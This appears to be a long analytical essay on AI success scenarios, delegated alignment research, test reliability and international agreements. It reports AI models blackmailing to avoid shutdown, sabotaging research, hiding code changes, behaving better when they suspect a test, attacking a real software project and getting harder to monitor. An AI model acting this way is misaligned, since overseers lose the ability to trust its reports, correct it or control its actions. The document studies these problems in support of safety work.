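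Because entrants had to begin from success, they also had no way to report that a path fails. In scenario scrutiny, the most useful result is the place where a writer gets stuck. In the contest, a writer who got stuck on alignment could invent an algorithm, leave the question vague or drop out. The Millennium Project, whose team won a fourth prize, reports about 500 registrations, so some 350 never became finished entries. Most of these registrants probably ran out of time or had nobody to make a video. But if any gave up because they could find no believable way to keep AGI safe, the results don't include that conclusion.

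Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the finalists' worlds were. The finalists worried about the climate and powerful corporations, but few were pessimistic about alignment, and he thought many entrants did not realise that it was difficult. Under the rules, an entrant who had never heard of the alignment problem could answer the safety question without noticing it. But the rules can't fully explain the lack of pessimism, because a writer who knew the problem well could have described people struggling with it, as Wagner did.

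Before entering, Wagner had also pointed out a gap in the rules. A world could satisfy nearly all of them in 2045, with life improving every year, while its AIs were on course to destroy humanity in 2050. He expected the judges to mark such an entry down for not being aspirational. But the people in that world would have the same evidence as the people in a successful one, and readers could not tell from a timeline ending in 2045 which of the two an entrant had described.

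### The case for giving people something to aim at

The institute ran the contest mainly because films and news reports about the future are overwhelmingly dystopian. It argued that people can't steer a technology well unless they know where they want to go, and that they have to imagine the possibilities before they can choose. It also hoped to find new collaborators and better ways of talking about risk. People who hear only vivid warnings may start to reject a technology because disaster is possible, however unlikely, so the institute wanted realistic good outcomes to describe as well.

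This is a sound reason to ask what a good future would contain. Entrants had to decide how people would share wealth, what they would do without jobs and whose rights would improve, and they could answer these questions without knowing how to align an AI. For example, "To Light" gives every person an equal share of humanity's future resources and includes communities that refuse life-extending medicine. Readers can decide whether they would like to live there even if they don't believe the timeline.

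The institute also wanted roadmaps that might inspire its policy work, and the happy ending is a bigger problem for that purpose. One commenter called it actively harmful to choose projects on the basis of fiction, particularly fiction with unrealistic constraints. Wagner replied that ambitious start-ups often begin with a story that is just as improbable, such as a plan to build a private rocket, sell launches to NASA and use the profits to reach Mars. The comparison supports having an ambitious goal, but a rocket company finds out quickly when a step has failed and can usually build another rocket.

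Yass's experience is the best evidence that the exercise can produce ideas. He entered because people were saying that nobody could satisfy the rules, and he thought he saw a way. Before entering, he could see no answer to the rivalry between governments and had to hope that companies would behave well. Afterwards he had one possible answer, though he said there was "no guarantee" that it would work. So the format can help someone find a proposal worth testing, but somebody still has to test it. Vivid stories may also make readers more confident in a future than the arguments for it justify, which is another reason to test ideas separately from inventing them.

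The institute did not present the winners as policy, and in a 2023 podcast about eight of the worlds it said that it endorsed none of them. Wagner had suggested a second contest on how everything could go wrong, to balance the first. The institute later ran a similar contest, "Superintelligence Imagined", which according to FAD Magazine offered five prizes of $10,000 for work that helped the public understand what superintelligence could mean for them. But two separate contests produce one set of hopeful stories and another of frightening ones, and neither involves taking a hopeful route and finding the step at which it fails.

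### The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways

The Foresight Institute, another non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, held a contest for visions of 2045. The winning world, "Cities of Orare", depends on AI-powered prediction markets, much as "Peace Through Prophecy" does. The institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* says detailed scenarios should lead people to ask which steps they could take now. This contest thus had a similar aim to the 2022 one, and it also started from a good outcome.

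AI Pathways, which the institute published in August 2025, gives more detail about how its futures could come about. Its two scenarios run to 2035 rather than 2045. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as starting points for criticism and stress-testing, not as predictions or endorsements. Each scenario includes a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible and the tensions within it. Vitalik Buterin and Anthony Aguirre were among those who contributed ideas.

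In the first scenario, people build "tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control and do not act as independent agents. The second follows "d/acc", Buterin's term for speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies, so that society can withstand attacks without giving one company or government control. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind the project, presented both as alternatives to the race towards AGI and discussed combining them.

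Tool AI deals with alignment much as "Hall of Mirrors" does, by not building the systems that would be hardest to align. If everyone keeps to this, nobody has to verify the goals of a superhuman agent. The plan depends on that restraint, but a company can gain customers by letting its tools act more independently, and companies already train agents to do long tasks. The d/acc scenario requires less restraint but needs defence to keep up with attack. The two scenarios are also harder to combine than they look, because the more groups can build advanced AI, the more of them have to resist turning a tool into an agent.

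The project worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about the main milestones, and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. Unlike entrants in the 2022 contest, who competed for prizes by inventing a route to a good future, forecasters could discuss whether the world would follow one and say that a milestone would probably not happen.

A low forecast probability may mean that a step is nearly impossible, or only that hardly anyone is working on it. In the second case, publishing the scenario might change the odds. Forecasters can also judge whether a milestone will arrive on time without judging whether it would make anyone safer. Even if Metaculus users were confident that most companies would adopt tool AI by 2030, someone would still have to work out what would happen if one company didn't.

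## The step where alignment has to be solved and checked

The winning contest worlds had no way to tell an aligned AGI from a deceptive one, and the more carefully written stories run into the same problem later. At some point people begin to rely on AI systems they could no longer overrule, and the ending then depends on whether those systems are trustworthy. Tool AI and the normal-technology route try to avoid this by ensuring that people never trust any system that far, but nearly every other story reaches this point eventually.

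Many of these stories solve alignment by having AI do the research. Karnofsky's Magma uses its first safe system to align the next one, OpenBrain lets Safer-3 design Safer-4, and Plan A sets enormous numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment during its pause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the appeal in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. Alignment might need a lot of work quickly, and people are slow and few. He allows that a little human work might be enough, but he doesn't want to count on it. He calls an AI that could safely take over the job an "alignment MVP", after the start-up term "minimum viable product", and credits the idea to Jan Leike of Anthropic.

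### The delegated-research argument

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a chain of model generations. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The chain has four steps:

1. A model becomes good enough to do useful alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests.
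2. The model is honest enough to do this work sincerely. In particular it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
3. People and models together estimate how likely it is that the next model is scheming, and people check the estimate.
4. If the risk looks low, the next model joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. AI does more of the research each time, until people hand over the main responsibility.

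If the models aren't capable enough, everybody will notice, because the experiments will fail and no solution will appear. Dishonesty is harder to notice, since a scheming model would try to look sincere, but at least researchers know they have to look for it. The check on the results can fail without anyone noticing, even when every model is sincere. The researchers would then have a persuasive but wrong assessment that the next model is safe, and they would go on to the handover as planned.

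### Why delegation might work

Models already do useful alignment research when someone can measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For up to two days, the agents could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip, check the benchmark scores and try again. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults.

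The agents' best methods worked for all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers. The comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents don't have to be better to be useful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents also outperformed people on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, which matters for later steps.

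Small steps are supposed to keep the checking manageable. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor and the people working with it may be able to align it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes AIs doing alignment research that put much of their early effort into experiments to improve how people evaluate AI work, which would help with the harder questions later.

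A pause allows time for all of this. Astral Codex Ten admits that Plan A has "a sort of bootstraps problem", because the AIs doing the research may not be aligned themselves. But they would be closer to today's models than to a superintelligence, so methods that mostly work now might mostly work on them, with containment as a backup. Their first task is to help produce AIs that do good alignment research instead of faking it. After that, the world can put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, it replaces today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment people can prove.

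### Errors that nobody notices

Chen and colleagues chose faults for which researchers can check a fix with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the rest of the research. Researchers can easily see whether the code for an experiment runs, but they have to judge how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a superhuman one, and experts may all judge this wrongly. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because somebody runs an experiment that exposes them, but an error in alignment research may not be exposed until the model is released.

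AI could make these errors harder to find. Training rewards a model for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for.

The AIs would also produce far more work than people could read. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, which amounts to 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. If 10,000 people reviewed it, each would have to cover 10 million researcher-years annually. In practice they would read a small selection and have to trust the AIs that selected it.

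Even if every paper is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose researchers start by putting the chance that the next model is scheming at 50 per cent, then read ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33 per cent. Copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots. In the case studies of *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, separate reruns of a project arrived at the same strategies and the same failures, so rerunning a project adds little independent evidence.

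Companies already have to combine evidence in this way. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four are largely independent. However, the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones presumably both depend on tests, so a model that recognises tests could undermine both. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations.

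### Soares's objection and Kokotajlo's doubts

In a comment that Zvi quotes, Nate Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, but he doubts that its Plan A would work as written. He thinks people and AIs doing alignment research together will probably end up agreeing on something false. He thinks the truth is most likely that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods and that everyone should back off, but he expects people to push on instead of listening. He doesn't think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal, because an especially competent and lucky world might heed the warning signs and switch to a full shutdown.

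The first half of this is hard to test, because Soares already has a view of the right answer. Someone who thinks modern methods might work would see growing agreement between people and AIs as progress. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to worry that doesn't depend on his view. If reviewers' approval decides which results survive, people and AIs could agree on something false even though a good solution exists.

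Researchers can at least measure how good the reviewers are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give AIs research problems that people solved too recently for the answers to be in the training data. These exercises can't reproduce superhuman research, but if reviewers missed most of the planted errors in ordinary papers, that would be a good reason to delay a handover.

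There is some evidence against Soares's doubt that people would listen. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a company in a race did act on a bad result, but it gave up only one release, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Soares is talking about a result that would require companies to give up the whole approach, which would be a much bigger sacrifice.

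Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the research. He thinks people could probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well. A few months would not be enough, because developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. With only human researchers, even a decade would probably be too short. A billion fast AI researchers might need only a few years, but he starts counting when those AIs are already honest and aligned. Getting them to that point, and verifying it, would take additional time. Overall, he expects the world not to solve the problem in time.

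### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether training can make models honest enough. Anthropic had found in 2025 that Claude and other companies' models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's original training data predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail work, so the model couldn't have read about the test there.

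| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because training on conversations in which Claude only advises a person facing a dilemma changed what Claude did when it faced one itself. This training also used one twenty-eighth as much data as the training in the row above. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved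 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The manager in Karnofsky's failure story had the same problem with the chart that showed fewer and fewer incidents.

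Others have had less success. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers used documents about aligned AIs in an intermediate stage of a model's training. This affected the model's behaviour in situations close to the documents, but in realistic chats and agent tasks it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs. After the blackmail work, Anthropic researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

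These findings are compatible, because training can carry over surprisingly far in one case and hardly at all in another, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why their methods work, that they tested mainly smaller models, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The important case for delegated research is how a model behaves when it really could take over, and people can't safely test that.

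### Tests that models recognise

Good test results mean less if the model knows or suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic reports a lower figure because it measures something narrower, the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a choice it makes. This share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

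A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that a task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated 57 per cent of the time without this information and 53 per cent with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 when neither was told about the benchmark, so it may really have improved, though it may have suspected a test then too.

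Tests are still informative when a model behaves badly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project run by people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Tests can therefore still reveal that a model is misaligned, but they are becoming worse at showing that it is aligned, which people need to know before a handover.

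Monitoring models is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Plan A assumes that people will still be able to read AIs' reasoning in the 2030s, because companies that no longer have to race will have no reason to make it unreadable. That may be true once there is a deal, but models are already getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, so companies might have to go back to older designs.

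### A developer's own plan, two years later

*The Checklist* (September 2024) sets out what a company like Anthropic would have to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as a personal view, not company policy. In the first of its three chapters, on preparation, the company keeps up with its competitors in capabilities, solves alignment for the earliest transformative systems, and makes those systems reliably harmless, with safeguards that would work even if the systems tried to cause harm. The second chapter is called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and the third covers life after transformative AI.

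Anthropic has kept up in capabilities and made progress on alignment, partly through *Teaching Claude Why*, which Bowman co-authored. Harmlessness is further off. AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

AI systems have already started doing alignment research, which is Bowman's second chapter, although nobody has finished the first. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested ran on a Claude model, and giving them researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results. But the agents worked on faults that benchmarks can measure, not on questions that people find hard to judge. Models also help with the checking. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug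 the systems their developers used to evaluate them.

In a later plan, Anthropic's alignment researchers say that when their alignment process appears to have worked, they want to be confident that the model really is aligned. They think it unlikely that they will understand alignment well enough in time, and "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded".

A commenter on *The Checklist* adds that people can defer to AIs only if the AIs, besides not being badly misaligned, have good judgement and make a real effort on questions where hardly anyone could check the answer. The commenter would want more than three years between the arrival of such AIs and the time when competition forces companies to build substantially superhuman ones. A deal like Plan A's could provide those years. Without a deal, a company would need a lead of about that length over all its rivals to have the same time.

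## International agreement in the stories and in history

A deal between governments provides the time to check AI systems in many success stories. In the most detailed ones, rival governments restrain a technology they each want and let foreign inspectors check their compliance. They have about three years in *AI 2040* to go from prototype equipment to worldwide enforcement, and must then stay in the deal until about 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a deal with no fixed end date.

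Governments have met each of these demands at some time, but they have much less experience meeting all of them at once for a new technology.

### Nine precedents

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls. It examines what powers each arrangement had and who broke its rules. The table below gives similar information and adds how long each agreement took to come into effect, counting from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks.

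| Agreement | From proposal to force | Inspection | Compliance and lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed June 1946, never in force | An international authority would have run dangerous nuclear facilities and inspected the rest | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 to October 1963 (5 years) | None; each side relied on its own instruments | Members moved their tests underground; still in force |
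| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 to March 1970 (11 years) | International inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons; nuclear powers largely exempt | Iraq and Libya cheated, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 to March 1975 (6½ years) | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme; still in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to April 1997 (17 years) | Routine visits to declared sites; short-notice visits elsewhere on request | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining; still in force |
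| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 to January 1989 (2 years) | None; countries report their own production | Members ended nearly all use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals; still in force |
| START | May 1982 to December 1994 (12½ years) | Regular visits, exchanges of data, permanent monitors at a missile factory | Both sides made the cuts; expired in 2009 after 15 years |
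| New START | April 2009 to February 2011 (under 2 years) | Up to 18 visits a year | Visits stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | November 2013 to January 2016 (2 years) | Continuous monitoring of Iran's main nuclear sites | Iran kept the main limits, America left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

These are famous cases, and eight of the nine took effect. Proposals that failed early rarely become famous, so the table makes agreement look easier than it is.

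### How quickly governments have agreed

Three of the agreements took about two years, so the timetable in *AI 2040* has precedents, but each had an advantage that an AI deal would lack. New START replaced START, which was about to expire, and its negotiators inherited the earlier treaty's definitions, procedures and experienced inspectors. START itself had taken more than twelve years. The Iran deal put nuclear limits on only one country, in return for relief from sanctions. The Montreal Protocol covered chemicals for which industry could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits before the treaty existed.

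The Iran talks offer a useful model for the temporary halt in training at the start of Plan A because Iran froze part of its nuclear program well before the final agreement. Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped its most sensitive enrichment and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants while diplomats worked on the full agreement.

In an earlier freeze, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without any inspections, while they discussed a ban. The freeze ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared during the talks, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A country that stopped training AI could similarly use the time to design its next model, and inspectors who confirmed that its data centres were idle could not tell what its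 researchers were planning.

### What inspectors would have to see

START is the nearest precedent for inspections between two rivals. American monitors spent years at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory in Russia, much as Plan A's inspectors would watch chip factories.

Inspectors would have to check what AI chips are used for as well as count them, because the same chip can serve customers, run a permitted safety experiment or train a forbidden model. Missile inspectors did not face this problem, but biological weapons inspectors would, since a fermenter can produce a vaccine or a pathogen. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors who could read their training code.

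Inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which shows that private companies can tolerate inspections. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A government may hesitate to accuse another country openly, or to invite the same treatment in return. The right to inspect is therefore weaker in practice than on paper if each inspection requires a political decision.

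The test ban and the Montreal Protocol worked without inspectors because violations can be detected from outside the country responsible. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere leave fallout, and in 2018 scientists measuring the air discovered that someone was still producing a banned ozone-destroying gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a training run leaves no trace in the air that would show outsiders what the model has learned.

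### Giving up something valuable

Governments have mostly banned weapons that they did not value highly. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet leadership disagreed, and after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 it expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

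AI is much more valuable than anthrax. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, notes that its developers are mostly civilian engineers, and considers a complete ban on military uses unlikely. The paper describes restrictions on particular uses as more promising.

Under Plan A, both countries keep very capable AI systems and grow rich from them, so the plan is closer to START, which let each side keep thousands of warheads, than to a ban. Its smaller members get a bargain similar to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries access to peaceful nuclear technology if they renounce the bomb. But that treaty mainly restrained countries that had no bomb, while an AI deal has to restrain the two leading countries first.

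### How long agreements last

Seven of the eight agreements that took effect were still legally in force ten years later. That is a better record than Plan A expects for its own deal, which it gives only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good shape. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger danger than hidden projects, which it gives about a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the deal or forcing its members' hand.

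The team's pessimism is easier to understand given how long the agreements worked as intended. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning. New START formally lasted 15 years, but inspections stopped after nine, at first because of COVID-19. Astral Codex Ten cites START, New START and the Iran deal as reasons not to let Plan A drag on. Together the two START treaties provided about 24 years of inspections with a short gap between them, which would be enough for Plan A. The Iran deal involved more hostile parties, and its most powerful member, the United States, left after a little over two years.

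A short-lived deal may be worse than none. The post on Plan A's insights warns that an ineffective slowdown could use up political support while the world's stock of chips grows. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 per cent if they cap compute crudely for the same period, and 20 per cent if there is no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the benefit of a deal depends heavily on how well governments run it.

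### Friedman's case against the bargain

Dave Friedman's critique of *AI 2040* is mostly about why governments would want such a deal. Friedman argues that the plan treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain both sides would accept. America and China can both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research, who inspects facilities with military links, and how to divide the gains.

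Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would refuse these concessions. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would regard it as containment. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar problem. America would have given up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Even after disarmament, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have built one.

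A calculation shows when fear of catastrophe can overcome this difficulty. Suppose America expects 70 per cent of the benefits of advanced AI if the race continues, China expects 30 per cent, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent in a race and 5 per cent under a deal, America gains from the deal only if it gets more than 66 per cent of the benefits, so it would reject an equal split. China gains only if America gets less than 72 per cent.

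If leaders put the risk at 50 per cent without a deal and 15 per cent with one, which is close to what Kokotajlo believes, America would accept any share above 41 per cent, and China would accept an American share of up to 82 per cent. So common danger can create room for a bargain, but only if leaders believe the danger is large and that a deal would reduce it a lot. They would still have to agree on where in that range to settle.

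Friedman doubts that leaders will come to see things this way just by learning more. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a share in an international system that exposes their research and limits the Party's power.

His next objection is that in Plan A, America quickly acquires something like China's command over industry, and China acquires something like America's openness to auditors. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but bad at independent audits and truthful disclosure. America has strong courts and private expertise, but its government cannot easily reorganise an industry, because Congress controls the money and owners can sue.

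States can change more than this suggests. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated its intermediate-range missiles. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars within about two months of the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the Soviet change followed the arrival of a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the inspections covered particular missile sites. Plan A requires both countries to change at the same time and across a much larger part of the economy.

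Friedman also argues that monitoring can show a state whether its rival is breaking the rules, but cannot make it want to stay in the agreement. In the calculation above, suppose the two countries agree on an equal split, and a few years later America expects 90 per cent of the benefits of a renewed race. It would then want a share of more than 53 per cent in return for staying, even if inspectors proved that China had never cheated.

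History supports him on this point. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal, but the United States left anyway. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, because it wanted to build the defences that the treaty forbade. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* discusses both the desirability and the feasibility of arms control, and better monitoring equipment mainly helps with feasibility.

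A deal's legal form also affects how easily a president can abandon it. The Iran deal was not a treaty, so a new president could leave it without asking Congress. A formal treaty would be politically harder to abandon, but it is also harder to get because it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

Other countries also have their own interests. Astral Codex Ten describes the chip-making places outside America and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and money. After America restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions, but these took effect only in the summer and autumn of 2023. This is some evidence for both views. A delay of nearly a year would take up much of a three-year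 timetable.

Friedman sees some hope for cooperation and would start with crisis hotlines, advance notifications, joint tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. Obligations would be narrow at first, with procedures for disputes and withdrawal. Plan A would be a possible but distant endpoint.

Nuclear arms control developed roughly like this, but 28 years passed between the test ban and the signing of START. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging example. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century, and by 1992 they had agreed to end it almost completely by 1996 in rich countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, a gradual approach has to move at least that fast, and it would not have a cheap substitute to make each step easier.

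### What a crisis can change

Plan A's defenders reply that what is politically possible can change suddenly. Zvi points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that seemed impossible until the parties signed them, and that almost nobody in January 2020 expected months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in payments to households. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, and that the winners are those with a plausible plan ready.

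The Cuban Missile Crisis is good evidence that a crisis can lead to a quick agreement, though not necessarily a demanding one. After years of stalled talks, America, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban treaty less than ten months after the crisis ended. They avoided the hardest question, how many inspections to allow, by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The result was less demanding than the ban negotiators had been discussing.

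Tension can also stop diplomacy. In November 1983, during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles when new American missiles arrived in Europe. COVID-19 mostly shows what governments will do to their own citizens. Internationally, America and China quarreled over it, and members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States. The comparison with COVID-19 therefore makes sudden national regulation of AI more believable than a sudden international deal.

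Zvi accepts that a bargain may not exist. Yishan, a critic he discusses, thinks China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that makes American superiority permanent. If so, Zvi thinks even a wise American government could not agree to equality without getting a lot in return, though desperate circumstances might change this. He also expects that when both sides have a lot to gain, they will often find a way to trade.

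### A technology that threatens its owner

Kokotajlo sees a parallel with nuclear non-proliferation, in which a leading power also restrained itself to get a deal, but he thinks the differences make an AI deal more attractive. A country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, whereas he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. A president also can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, but superintelligence would be useful in domestic power struggles, so many Americans would have reasons to want a deal even if China did not exist.

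This is a serious reply to Friedman, because it reduces the value of what each side gives up. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would gain nothing by building one secretly. But the government has to believe it would lose control, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging example. Pathogens can kill the people who make them, and the Sverdlovsk leak did kill Soviet citizens, yet the programme continued. Its leaders evidently thought they could manage the risk. The argument about dictatorship can also work in the opposite direction, since a leader may want the technology in order to gain more power at home. Friedman makes a similar point about the Chinese Communist Party.

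Kokotajlo prefers to compare the daily work of an agreement with the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries were close to being enemies before the war, but their staffs worked together constantly to defeat Germany, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. This shows that governments can cooperate closely without much trust. However, they agreed on the enemy because Germany had attacked or declared war on each of them. American and Chinese leaders would first have to agree that uncontrolled AI was a comparable threat. The wartime alliance also fell apart soon after Germany surrendered.

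### US–China contacts in 2026

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were talking regularly about AI, but neither had promised to slow down. After Trump and Xi met in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, while America at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held talks in September even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

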